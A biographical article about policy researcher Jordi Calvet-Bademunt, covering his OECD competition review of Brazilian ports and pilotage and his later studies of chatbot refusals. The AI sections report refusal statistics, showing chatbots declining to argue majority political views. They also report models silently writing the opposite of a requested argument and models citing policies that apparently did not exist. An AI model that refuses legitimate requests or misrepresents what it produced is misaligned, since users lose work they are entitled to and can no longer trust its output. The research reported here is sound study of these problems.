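# Jordi Calvet-Bademunt: from competition policy to research on AI and free speech

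## Legal training, law firms and the OECD

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt is a Spanish lawyer and policy analyst who studies freedom of expression online and in artificial intelligence. He is a Senior Research Fellow at The Future of Free Speech, an independent think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States. Earlier in his career, he worked on competition law and policy, for companies in private practice and for governments at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

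He took a double degree in law and business administration at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and a Master of Laws at the College of Europe in Bruges, Belgium. The college is a postgraduate institute for European studies, founded in 1949, and many of its graduates work in or around European Union institutions.

Most public information about these years comes from two short biographies. He wrote one for the Internet Society's *2023 Fellows*, a page introducing that year's early-career fellows. The other is his current staff page at The Future of Free Speech, *Jordi Calvet-Bademunt*. He worked at law firms in Brussels, London and Madrid, where he advised companies in cases involving antitrust investigations. Neither biography names the firms or dates the jobs. In 2023 he gave his combined time at the OECD and the law firms as more than eight years, while the staff page gives it as "about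 a decade". Neither page divides the total, so it is unclear how much of that time he spent at law firms.

Competition policy means the laws and government measures that keep markets open to rivals. Its best-known part is antitrust law, which forbids companies from fixing prices together (a cartel) or abusing a dominant position. CADE, Brazil's competition authority, makes the usual argument for competition policy, that competition eases the upward pressure market power puts on prices and leaves room for investment in research and technology. Antitrust lawyers mostly deal with companies' conduct, but governments also shut out rivals, often unintentionally, through licences that only established firms can get or fixed quotas of permits. The best-documented part of Calvet-Bademunt's OECD work concerned such government restrictions.

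The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries. It is separate from the European Union, and governments do not have to follow the advice in its reviews. Neither biography lists a post at an EU institution, although Calvet-Bademunt has a degree from Bruges and worked in Brussels. He describes his Brussels work as being for a law firm.

At the OECD he led projects in Brazil and Colombia, where he supervised the design of reforms to promote competitiveness, and he took part in projects in Ecuador, Peru and Tunisia. He also led the organisation of two OECD conferences on antitrust. His biography does not include the titles of these projects or conferences. The OECD carried out peer reviews of the competition regimes of Peru in 2018 and Ecuador in 2020. In a peer review, a country agrees to have its laws and institutions examined. These reviews may be the projects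 he refers to, but this is unconfirmed. The OECD does name him in connection with its work in Brazil.

### The Brazil review

The OECD (2022) published the results as *OECD Competition Assessment Reviews: Brazil*. Calvet-Bademunt co-led the team with Ania Thiemann and Gaetano Lapenta. According to the OECD's acknowledgements, the rest of the team was four more people from its Competition Division and two from CADE, two senior competition experts supervised the team closely, and two outside professors helped quantify the benefits. The acknowledgements do not attribute chapters to individual authors, so no single recommendation can be credited to him.

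The OECD review covered ports and civil aviation in Brazil. More than 98% of the country's exports by volume, and more than 92% of its imports, travel by water. In the foreword, CADE's president, Alexandre Cordeiro Macedo, called the review's timing ideal because Brazil was then in the process of joining the OECD.

A competition assessment is a search through a sector's laws for rules that restrict competition more than their purpose requires. The OECD describes the procedure in an annex. The team began in the first half of 2021 by collecting about 230 pieces of legislation, including laws, decrees, auction notices and concession contracts. It also asked people in the industry which rules caused problems, through interviews and an online survey that drew 63 responses from the port sector and 31 from aviation.

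The team then read the texts against a checklist with four groups of questions, about whether a rule limits the number or range of suppliers, limits their ability to compete, weakens their incentive to compete, or narrows the choices and information open to customers. A single "yes" is enough to send a provision on for further study, and nearly 1,250 provisions met that test. The bar is deliberately low, since almost any licence requirement would meet it.

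For each of these, the team tried to establish the lawmakers' aim, from the law's preamble or the officials in charge of it, and then whether the rule did harm in practice. This cut the list to 618 barriers, though the team dropped some provisions only because it had narrowed the sectors to the services that matter most to business. For the remaining rules, it looked for alternatives that would restrict suppliers less and still serve the original aim, borrowing from other countries where it could. It tested drafts on an advisory group of senior Brazilian officials before submitting 368 recommendations.

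Some of these proposals would change the structure of a whole market. The team recommended, for instance, that no company should control competing airports, and that owners of jet-fuel infrastructure at large airports should have to give rival suppliers access on fair terms. It also wanted to end the monopoly of the labour pools through which terminal operators in public ports must register and hire dock workers. Other proposals were more administrative, such as reducing the number of agencies that must approve a new port facility.

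The last step was to estimate what consumers would gain. The OECD uses a standard formula for this:

CB = (ρ + ½ερ²) × R

Here CB is the consumer benefit, R is the sector's revenue, ρ is the percentage by which the restriction raises prices, and ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a price change. The first term is the money customers save on what they already buy, and the second is the gain from the extra purchases they make at the lower price. When the elasticity is unknown, the OECD assumes a value of 2, which simplifies the formula to (ρ + ρ²) × R. In a market with revenue of 1 billion Brazilian reais (BRL), a reform that lowers prices by 10% would save customers BRL 100 million on existing purchases and bring them another BRL 10 million in benefit from new ones, for a total of BRL 110 million.

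The assumption about elasticity looks arbitrary but matters little here. With an elasticity of 1, the same reform would be worth 105 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on ρ, the expected fall in price, which is the hardest number for an analyst to observe before the reform. The method also holds the quality of the service constant. That may matter little for airport shops, but for a service meant to prevent shipwrecks, it ignores the main point of dispute between the two sides.

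The OECD forecast savings of between BRL 700 million and BRL 1 billion a year for the Brazilian economy, an estimate it called conservative. The forecast covers only those of the 368 recommendations whose effects the team could quantify.

### The single rotation shift for ship pilots

One recommendation concerns maritime pilots, specialists in local waters who help ships' captains enter or leave port. In Brazil, most large vessels must hire one. The Navy regulates the profession through its Directorate of Ports and Coasts, and at the time of the review it counted 624 pilots in 20 pilotage zones.

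The OECD's *Ports sector* chapter explains that a Navy regulation prevented these pilots from competing by putting them on a single rotation shift. A 1997 law let them work alone, form associations or take jobs with companies, and most zones had two or more pilot organisations. But in each zone the pilots' representative drew up one list of all the licensed pilots on active duty, whichever organisation they belonged to. When a ship needed a pilot, the first pilot on the list got the job and afterwards went back to the bottom. Pilots on a rest period stayed off the list until it was over. Pilots could not refuse a ship, on pain of suspension, and ships had to accept the pilot they were assigned.

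So a shipping company that thought one association too expensive could not switch to another. The pilot at the top of the list had a monopoly on that job. The rule clearly limited customers' ability to decide from whom they buy, which is one of the restrictions on the OECD's checklist.

Until 2012 the Navy set the price of pilotage when pilots and shipping companies could not agree. A decree that year gave the task to a new national commission, which set maximum prices for three zones and faced a series of lawsuits. The government abolished the commission in January 2019. The Navy could still settle price disputes but had no duty to, and it did so only when a court ordered it to. Otherwise, pilots' representatives and shipping agents negotiated prices, and the pilots had most of the bargaining power. Even the general price lists favoured the pilots. Courts used the lists as a guide in disputes,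 so pilots could cite them when a shipping company came to renew a cheaper contract of its own.

The OECD could find few current prices because contracts are often confidential, so it relied on two older comparisons. Abremar, the association of cruise lines in Brazil, told Congress in 2016 that taking a ship in and out of port cost USD 32,500 in Brazil against a world average of USD 7,870. Abremar chose that comparison, and its members pay these bills. The federal audit court (TCU), which has no such stake, found a wider gap in 2019. Two manoeuvres cost an average of about BRL 135,000 in Brazilian ports and BRL 21,000 in a group of foreign ones, a difference of 529%. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which foreign ports are included. For a ship of 138,000 tonnes, Santos charged roughly nine times as much as Barcelona but only about three times as much as Miami.

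High prices alone do not show that the rotation is at fault. Many countries run pilotage as a regulated monopoly of licensed pilots, which the OECD's own chapter lists as one of the two most common systems in the world. Brazil stood out because it combined a rota that took away the customer's choice with the lack of a regulator to limit what the pilot could charge. The OECD's argument is strongest when it rests on this combination, and its recommendation accordingly gives Brazil two options, which are to let customers choose their pilot or to regulate prices.

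It could abolish the single rotation shift and let pilots compete for ships. Or it could keep the rotation and have an independent body apply some form of price control based on objective criteria.

The OECD did not dispute that the rotation served safety. The rotation spread the work so that no pilot was on duty while exhausted, kept someone available at all hours, and gave every pilot enough practice to stay competent. The audit court had found that Brazil had one of the lowest rates of pilotage accidents among the countries it looked at. Any replacement would therefore have to account for fatigue, preserve the exercises pilots need to renew their qualifications, and guarantee uninterrupted service. But the OECD left the design to the Brazilian authorities, which is the weak point of the proposal. If shipping companies could choose their pilots, they might well give most of the work to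 a few, who would grow tired while the others got too little practice. Somebody would have to cap hours and reserve a minimum number of manoeuvres for each pilot, and with enough of those rules the system would start to resemble a rota again. Price control would not require a new way of assigning pilots.

The team also suggested that Brazil reconsider the rule that pilots must be Brazilian nationals, and that the Navy stop fixing the number of pilots in each zone, or at least review the numbers at set intervals. Navy data gave some support to changing how the numbers were set. In two zones each pilot spent more than 100 hours a month on manoeuvres, and in two others fewer than 10. The team also looked at exemption certificates, which let an experienced captain bring a ship in without a pilot. The law had allowed them since 1997, but as far as the OECD could discover, the Navy had not granted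 any. The team estimated by extrapolation that almost 1,000 captains might have qualified.

### Brazil's pilotage law of 2024

Brazil has since passed a law that does the opposite of what the OECD preferred on the rotation. When the review came out, Congress was already considering Bill 757/2022, which would have given ANTAQ, the federal agency for waterway transport, economic regulation of pilotage, including prices. That was close to the OECD's second option. The Senado Federal, the upper house, records that the bill became Law 14,813 of 15 January 2024. Its contents had changed by then.

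The law makes the single rotation shift compulsory in every pilotage zone, with the Navy approving each rota (Imprensa Nacional, 2024). This rule was previously a Navy regulation. In *Lula Sanctions Law Upholding Pilotage Interests Following Dispute with the Navy*, Malheiros (2024) noted that the Navy objected to making it a statute because the Navy can no longer alter the rotation by its own order.

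The outcome on prices is more mixed. By default, pilots and their customers negotiate prices freely, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) counted among the law's main innovations. Either side may ask the Navy to intervene if it can show an abuse of economic power or that prices are out of date. A temporary commission of pilots, shipowners and ANTAQ then has 45 days to give an opinion, which does not bind the Navy, and the Navy may fix a price for up to 12 months, renewable once. This fills part of the gap that opened in 2019 but is still some way from the independent price-setter that the OECD had in mind. The Navy did not want the job. Its director of ports and coasts, Admiral Renato Salgueirinho, said that economic regulation needs expertise and data and that his service was equipped for safety.

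The smaller recommendations fared no better, with one exception. The Navy may still set the number of pilots in each zone, but it must now review the number periodically, as the OECD had suggested. The OECD had also wanted more exemption certificates, so that experienced captains could avoid an unnecessary expense, but the certificates became more restricted. Only Brazilian captains of Brazilian-flagged ships up to 100 metres long can hold one, and at least two thirds of the crew must be Brazilian. In most cases, a ship of 500 gross tonnage or more must still pay the local pilots for being available, even if its captain has a certificate and doesn't use a pilot.

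In *Council investigates alleged cartel in the Port of Santos*, Malheiros (2024) reports the audit court's view that the rotation model creates a monopoly. The pilots' association, Praticagem do Brasil, cites the same court's finding that the rotation does not violate the economic order, because it fits the existing legal framework. Both can be true, since a monopoly created by law is lawful. The association also argues that pilotage quality fell in countries that introduced competition, and that many of them reversed the change after serious accidents. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and it gave no examples in the statement that Malheiros quotes. However, the OECD had written the same concern about safety into its own conditions.

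That second report concerns CADE, the OECD's partner in the review, which opened a cartel inquiry in August 2024 into pilots at Santos, the country's busiest port. Its officials had found a 2022 to 2027 agreement that set minimum reference rates for all pilots in the zone. The pilots answered that they had negotiated the rates freely with shipowners. CADE holds that sector rules may decide who serves which ship but do not allow competitors to set prices together. In February 2025 the agency dropped, for lack of evidence, a separate case based on a rival company's complaint that the dominant group in Santos kept the most lucrative manoeuvres for itself. The cartel inquiry was still open then, according to *Santos Port Pilots Win Legal Battle as Antitrust Agency Dismisses Inquiry* (Malheiros, 2025).

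The method has had more success in Brazil than the advice on pilots. The OECD team had held three workshops to teach officials how to assess rules, and in 2025 the finance ministry set up its own procedure for finding regulations that harm competition. *Ministry of Finance publishes first PARC report to improve ANTAQ regulation* (2025), by the law firm Demarest, describes the procedure's first report, which examined a rule on the port fee for scanning unopened cargo. The complaint about the rule came from the port users' association of Bahia, one of the groups the OECD team had interviewed for its review.

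## Harvard, the Internet Society and the posts at Vanderbilt

After the OECD, Calvet-Bademunt took a Master in Public Administration at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school. *HAFFS Leadership*, a list of the people who run the volunteer group Harvard Alumni for Free Speech, gives his degree as "MC/MPA 2023". MC stands for mid-career, a one-year version of the degree for people with several years of work experience. That puts him at Harvard in 2022–23, starting around the time the OECD published the Brazil review.

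His Internet Society profile, written while he was finishing the degree, gives his specialisation as "digital governance", while his current biography at The Future of Free Speech gives it as "tech and AI policy". Both could describe the same courses, but the later wording is closer to his current work.

He was also a research assistant at the school's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government, where he helped four senior fellows organise a year-long seminar series and draft a paper on regulating Big Tech.

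### The four fellows and their seminars

None of his biographies names the four fellows, and two of the biographies describe the group differently. An early one at LLRX, an online journal on law and technology, lists two former senior Justice Department officials, a former chair of the economics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications and broadcasting. The current staff biography omits the MIT economist and lists three Justice Department officials instead of two.

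Both versions almost certainly refer to the same people. Harvard Kennedy School's *Technology and Regulation Program Fellows* lists Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017; Eugene Kimmelman and Jonathan Sallet, two lawyers who had held senior posts at the Justice Department; and the economist Nancy Rose. The versions differ because one biography counts Rose as an economist and the other as a Justice official. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) shows that she ran economic analysis at the department's Antitrust Division from 2014 to 2016 and headed MIT's economics department from 2017 to 2020.

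This is an inference, because Harvard's list does not mention Calvet-Bademunt, but the other two fellows on it, the historian Chris Miller and the banker Ryan Nolan, do not fit. The newer biography drops the word "former", which makes it sound as if he had worked with serving officials. Kimmelman was the last of the three to leave the department, in August 2022.

The group knew much more about markets than about speech. Kimmelman had overseen the Antitrust Division from a more senior office in the department. Sallet and Rose had written together about how much weight to give companies' claims that merging would make them more efficient. Wheeler's field was telecommunications, and the FCC had adopted net neutrality under him, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Calvet-Bademunt, a competition lawyer who came from the OECD, would have found most of this familiar.

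The events Harvard labelled "Tech & Regulation" during his year there match the series he described. In September 2022, Sallet and Wheeler compared European, British and American approaches in *Choosing the Path for Digital-Platform Regulation* (2022). Kimmelman led a session in March 2023 on Britain's plans to regulate digital companies, and in April Sallet led *What the New World Can Teach the Old World About the Digital Markets Act* (2023).

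At the OECD, Calvet-Bademunt had looked for rules that governments could drop, while the Harvard fellows mostly discussed rules that governments might add. Antitrust authorities usually act after a company has broken the law, one case at a time, and a case against a large technology company can last for years. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law of 2022, gives the biggest platforms duties in advance, such as not ranking their own products above those of rivals. On 17 April 2023, Sallet led a study group, *A Regulatory Economist's Perspective on Lessons for Tech Sector Regulation*, on whether such rules do more good than harm in a fast-changing industry, with Rose as discussant. They looked for evidence in the past regulation of banks and telephone companies.

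The session closest to Calvet-Bademunt's later work was *The Supreme Court Takes Up Section 230*, on 6 February 2023. It covered content moderation, the decisions platforms make about which posts to remove or show to fewer people. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Supreme Court was about to hear *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether that protection also covers the posts a platform recommends. Wheeler reviewed the debate in the United States and Europe. Kimmelman and Sallet responded, along with Phil Verveer, who had been Wheeler's senior counselor at the FCC.

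Calvet-Bademunt's work at Harvard touched on online speech, though apparently as a side topic in a series about regulating large companies. Harvard Kennedy School now says the programme aims to develop regulation for problems ranging "from disinformation to the spread of hateful conduct online". The think tank he joined next also works on disinformation and hate, but looks for answers that do not restrict speech.

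The paper is harder to trace because Harvard's biographies of Wheeler and Sallet mention only that each was collaborating on "a paper on related topics", without giving a title. The programme's website lists an article by two of the four, Rose and Sallet's *Defending the Merger Efficiency Defense*, but it is a reply to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp about mergers. Calvet-Bademunt wrote only that he was helping to draft a paper, so it may never have appeared.

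### The Internet Society fellowship

While he was finishing the degree, the Internet Society chose him as one of its 2023 Early Career Fellows. The society, a nonprofit founded in 1992, promotes an open internet and supports the engineers who write the internet's technical standards.

Its page on that year's fellows lists 15 people from 14 countries. The page does not describe the curriculum, but some fellows wrote about what they hoped to do. A Romanian doctoral student planned to develop a podcast about start-ups, a Canadian investor had a project on biometric registries, and a Rwandan computer consultant hoped to gain new skills and professional contacts. Some of these "early career" fellows already had years of work experience. One had spent about nine years in banking in Ghana, and Calvet-Bademunt had spent years at law firms and the OECD.

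Several of the other fellows already worked on freedom of expression. Adeboro Odunlami, a Nigerian lawyer, had handled projects on free expression and content moderation, and Yan Naung Myint of Myanmar was at ARTICLE 19, an international organisation that defends free expression. Calvet-Bademunt's profile covers digital governance, Big Tech regulation, antitrust and his OECD projects. It does not mention speech or name a project for the fellowship. In early 2023 he was still introducing himself as a competition specialist who had taken up technology policy.

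### The Future of Free Speech

On 17 April 2023, the Danish think tank Justitia announced that it had opened its first American office, at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. According to Business Wire's *Global think tank Justitia opens first U.S. office at Vanderbilt*, the office would expand Justitia's Future of Free Speech project. Justitia's chief executive, Jacob Mchangama, would lead it and join the university as a research professor of political science.

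The project was meant to foster a global culture of free speech, especially where speech was under threat "in authoritarian states and democracies, online and offline". The inclusion of democracies is relevant to Calvet-Bademunt's job because much of his writing is about European and American policy.

The project has since become its own organisation, apparently within a year. By March 2024 it was issuing press statements under its own name. Vanderbilt University's current page, *The Future of Free Speech*, describes it as independent and does not mention Justitia. Mchangama is its founder and executive director. According to The Future of Free Speech's *Who We Are*, he is also a senior fellow at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American group that defends free speech and is best known for its work on university campuses.

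The Future of Free Speech is funded by foundations and individual donors. In *Our Funding*, it states that it keeps final authority over its research, from the choice of methods to the conclusions. Think tanks commonly publish such assurances about themselves. One of its funders is the Swedish Postcode Foundation, whose secretary general, Marie Dahllöf, said it was happy to support work on ways to tackle disinformation, hate and extremism without restricting freedom of speech.

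The think tank has close ties to Vanderbilt. Its office is there, its director is on the faculty, and it runs an annual Global Free Speech Summit with the university, the third of which is scheduled for October 2026. Despite these ties, it has criticised Vanderbilt publicly, though politely. When a reporter from the *Nashville Scene*, a local newspaper, was arrested in March 2024 while covering protests on the campus, The Future of Free Speech issued a public statement the same day. In another statement it welcomed Vanderbilt's decision to reconsider how it dealt with the media. It accepted that a private university has more freedom to set rules for its own property, but reminded Vanderbilt of its commitment to free speech.

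### Research fellow and visiting scholar

Calvet-Bademunt joined The Future of Free Speech between the spring of 2023, when his Internet Society profile listed only Harvard as his current work, and early 2024. His biographies do not give the date or a reason for the change of field. He has not said whether the February seminar on content moderation or the other fellows' work on expression turned his attention to speech.

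His first title was Research Fellow, which appears in his LLRX biography and in the note to an article republished there. In that article, he and Mchangama discussed their 2024 report on AI companies' rules for chatbots, his first large project on AI. A July 2024 copy of the think tank's staff list gives his title as Senior Research Fellow, so he was probably promoted in the first half of that year, unless LLRX was using an old title.

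The LLRX biography also lists him as a Visiting Scholar at Vanderbilt University. Universities usually give this title to outside researchers for a limited period, often without pay or teaching duties, but his biographies do not explain what the post involved or who appointed him. Vanderbilt's page on the think tank names no researcher except Mchangama.

It is also unclear whether he still holds the post. A December 2025 copy of his staff biography at The Future of Free Speech lists it. A June 2026 copy leaves it out and describes him as a Senior Research Fellow "with The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University". His short biography at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, leaves it out too.

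The December 2025 version of the page is weak evidence that he still held the post then. It listed articles about European platform regulation from the spring and summer of 2024 as his recent commentary, so the think tank had probably not revised the page for more than a year. The omission in 2026 is also weak evidence that he no longer held the post. The rest of the biography is nearly identical, and whoever updated the page may simply have shortened the sentence.

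The articles listed beside it had changed much more. In the older copy, all three were about the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms, including how they handle illegal content. One compared the DSA with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The three in the newer copy were about China's plans for governing AI, a Dutch warning about chatbots and President Trump's campaign against "woke AI". The selections are short and may reflect what the think tank wanted to promote, but they suggest that he changed subject a second time, from social media to AI, after moving from competition to speech.

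Calvet-Bademunt also chairs the programming committee of Harvard Alumni for Free Speech, which promotes free expression, academic freedom and a range of viewpoints among Harvard's students, staff and graduates. *About HAFFS* describes the group as a nonprofit with no paid staff and no affiliation with the university. Its advisers include Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union. As of August 2026, Calvet-Bademunt was the only person listed on the programming committee. The LLRX biography does not mention the role, so he may have taken it on after early 2024.

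## Research on what AI companies let chatbots say

In early 2024, popular chatbots often declined to write about political controversies. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) tried to measure how often this happened. They also examined the companies' usage policies, the published rules on what users may ask an AI service to do or produce. The report lists Calvet-Bademunt first, but its page on the think tank's website lists Mchangama first. Neither lists their individual contributions.

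### Six chatbots in January 2024

The two researchers started from a Stanford University index of ten leading AI developers and kept those with a free, web-based text chatbot. That left AI21 Labs' chat, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Coral and Inflection's Pi. On 8 January 2024 they collected each company's terms and usage policies and picked out the clauses on hate speech and misinformation.

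They then gave every chatbot the same 28 prompts, once each. They asked for the arguments behind a view in ten prompts and for a Facebook post defending one in the other 18. The topics included abortion, the origin of Covid-19, systemic racism and the legacy of European colonialism. They called this material "soft" hate speech, meaning opinions that may hurt members of a group but are not meant to harm them and do not amount to incitement under international law.

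A reply counted as an answer if it contained the requested content, even when most of it was rebuttal. When Pi listed the arguments against letting transgender women play in women's tournaments, it spent 55 words on them and 92 on why they were wrong, and it still passed. The authors dropped Coral because its replies were unreliable and often argued the opposite of what they had asked for. (In their later tests, a reply like that counted as a refusal.)

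The other five chatbots refused 58 of 140 requests, or 41%. AI21 Labs' chatbot answered 93% of its prompts, ChatGPT 71%, Gemini and Pi 46% each, and Claude 36%. On average, the chatbots supplied 94% of the requested arguments but only 39% of the Facebook posts. Claude supplied all of the arguments and none of the posts.

The prompts on transgender athletes show the pattern that worried the authors most. Four of the five chatbots wrote a Facebook post arguing that transgender women should be allowed in women's tournaments, but none would write one arguing that they should not. Claude refused both. The pair of prompts on banning abortion had the same result. The authors pointed to a 2023 Gallup poll in which 69% of Americans said transgender athletes should compete only on teams that match their birth gender, so the chatbots were refusing to argue for a majority view. One pair of prompts, submitted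 once, is weak evidence, but the same one-sided result from four companies' chatbots is less likely to be due to chance.

None of the six companies' written rules defined misinformation precisely or named the harm they were meant to prevent. Cohere's came closest, with a ban on "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures", but the authors criticized this rule because a company could use it to enforce an official line.

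They treated vague rules and frequent refusals as parts of one problem, although their data connect the two only loosely. The annexes from The Future of Free Speech show that AI21 Labs banned the "creation or dissemination of misinformation" without defining it, yet its chatbot answered almost every prompt. OpenAI's tool for checking text against its policies flagged one of the 28 prompts, while ChatGPT refused eight. The refusals probably had more to do with how the companies trained their models than with their published rules.

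Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama called their evidence anecdotal and warned that the results might change within a year, which they did. In April 2025 The Future of Free Speech published a retest in which the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 74% of the prompts, up from 51%. With newly added models from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, the figure was 85%.

### The ranking of October 2025

The larger study, The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, was published in October 2025 and also covers AI law in six jurisdictions. Calvet-Bademunt, by then also a visiting legal researcher at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, led the project with Mchangama and Isabelle Anzabi, a research associate at the think tank. The same three wrote the chapter on AI models, and Carlos Olea, a doctoral student in computer science at Vanderbilt, co-wrote its section on training. Calvet-Bademunt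 is the first-named author. Hirad Marami is credited with submitting and reviewing the prompts.

This time the team submitted 64 prompts to each of eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025. It then scored each model out of 66 points on a 27-question questionnaire and invited the companies to comment. The prompt results counted for 16 points, and the companies' terms and policies for another 16. The rest covered matters such as support for many languages, openness about training data and explicit commitments to free expression.

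| Model | Arguments supplied (of 24) | Facebook posts supplied (of 40) | All prompts | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 57.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 45.8% |
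| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | 21.9% |

Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen massacre. Among the companies from the 2024 report, the share of prompts answered rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google, and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the prompts had changed and more than doubled in number. But the mix of arguments and posts was about the same in both years, and Claude went from writing no posts to writing more than half of those requested. In The Future of Free Speech's press release, *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt said some models were "starting to engage instead of evade", while the rules behind them remained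 vague.

The overall ranking deserves less weight than the prompt results. Only 1.6 points out of 66 separate second place from fifth. Grok's first place also depends on its marks for terms and policies, where it earned 11 points out of 16 and no rival earned more than seven. xAI had no clauses on hate speech or disinformation, so the team apparently had little to mark down. Without that category, Grok would fall to fourth, behind GPT-5, Llama 4 and Gemini. Grok's high mark for policies is hard to reconcile with the team's view that answering prompts is not enough and that users need a stable, published framework.

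A different measure can reverse the ranking. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, placed Grok last in a study of how chatbots counter antisemitic and extremist content, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. A model that writes whatever the user asks for will tend to do well on the first test and badly on this one.

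### Larger tests and later ones

In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (2025), a chapter in the same publication, Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro made some of the sharpest criticisms of the method. They argued that small, hand-picked sets of prompts cannot reliably show how often models restrict speech, and cited the 2024 report as an example. Calvet-Bademunt's team largely conceded the point, acknowledging in its own chapter that it had chosen the prompts by consensus, submitted each one only once and worked only in English. The team offered the Princeton study as a partial remedy.

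Greene and Shapiro generated 264 questions automatically from 50 news headlines and asked four models to argue both sides of each. No model refused outright. But when asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. DeepSeek, for instance, defended public broadcasting when asked to argue against funding it. A user may not notice the switch, since the chatbot does not disclose it.

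Automation has its own problems. One of the questions was whether event organisers should always prioritise safety, and a model's refusal to argue against that hardly suppresses debate. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge which side each text took, and its judgments matched those of human coders 89% of the time. That is good enough to support the 22% figure, but it gives weaker support to the 11% and 13% they found when they asked the same two models for posts arguing "yes".

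In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content, published a test of whether AI models would criticise governments around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. The board sent the requests from Australia, where no such restrictions apply. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for protest flyers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes other models that cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump. The board found no sign that such policies existed and could not establish what caused the gap in refusal rates. The kind of refusals Calvet-Bademunt had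 studied therefore continued in 2026, but they varied greatly with the model and with whom the user wanted to criticise.

### The conference paper and the three-part test

Calvet-Bademunt is the sole author of *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, a 2026 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main research meetings. He argues that companies' restrictions on misinformation and disinformation should be based on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with more than 170 member states. He proposes criteria that engineers can use to check a draft rule, and he applies them to eight companies' policies as they stood on 21 January 2026. He found vague bans, poorly explained harms and little discussion of milder measures.

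Others had already proposed human rights as a basis for AI ethics, including Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). Calvet-Bademunt's version is narrower, and a company could act on it by rewriting a page of its website.

Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and it allows limits only if they pass a three-part test:

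- **Legality:** a law must set out the limit clearly enough for people to know what it forbids. For companies, Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors accept a detailed public policy instead of a law.
- **Legitimacy:** the limit must serve one of a closed list of aims, which are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the limit must be the least intrusive measure that works, and its cost to speech must be in proportion to what it protects.

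Inflection's policy of January 2024 barred users from generating harmful content, including "content that may spread misinformation", but did not define the term. Someone who wanted help with a post arguing that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory could not have told whether this was allowed, so the clause fails on legality. The policy also does not identify the harm, so it cannot be checked against the list of legitimate aims. Finally, it bans the content outright, with no sign that the company had considered letting Pi write the text and add a correction.

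A narrower clause would target a particular harm. It might forbid users to generate false statements about when, where or how to vote if they intend to pass them off as true. It would say that its purpose is to protect other people's right to vote, and it would exempt satire, journalism and research. If the user's purpose was unclear, the chatbot would offer the correct voting information before refusing. The company would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as a duty to label AI content, would not be enough. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) recommends such a duty for several subjects, including the practical process of elections.

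This wording is only an illustration, and it is too specific to cover a fake cure or an invented bank failure. A company that wrote its rules this way would need a separate clause for every harm it cared about. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly did this by listing six kinds of prohibited deception. The Future of Free Speech credited the policy for its definition but not for explaining the harm, since the policy gave reasons for only some of its restrictions. One item covered false or misleading information on "medical, health or science issues", which specifies the subject but could still apply to an honest mistake.

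Companies also have a reason to avoid definitions. Meta's misinformation rules for its social networks have not defined the term since at least 2023, according to Loyola University Chicago. As of June 2026, Meta's rationale included the statement that "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". This is a fair argument against a fixed list of forbidden claims, but a much weaker one against naming the harm, because the reasons for protecting an election do not change that quickly.

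### Should a company follow a treaty written for states?

Article 19 binds governments, not AI companies, as Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors acknowledged in both reports. They relied instead on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that every company should respect human rights, and on some companies' own promises. They also considered the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects more speech, but rejected it as a global standard because much of what it protects is illegal in other democracies.

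Google has made such a promise, as its policy lead for human rights, Alexandria Walden, said at an event summarised in The Future of Free Speech's *Symposium on AI, Free Speech, and Human Rights* (2023). She added that Google sets its rules according to each product's purpose, an approach that gives a company wide discretion. Calvet-Bademunt's team partly accepts this approach. The 2025 chapter applies the standard to general-purpose chatbots but exempts customer-service bots and other specialised tools, where strict controls are often appropriate.

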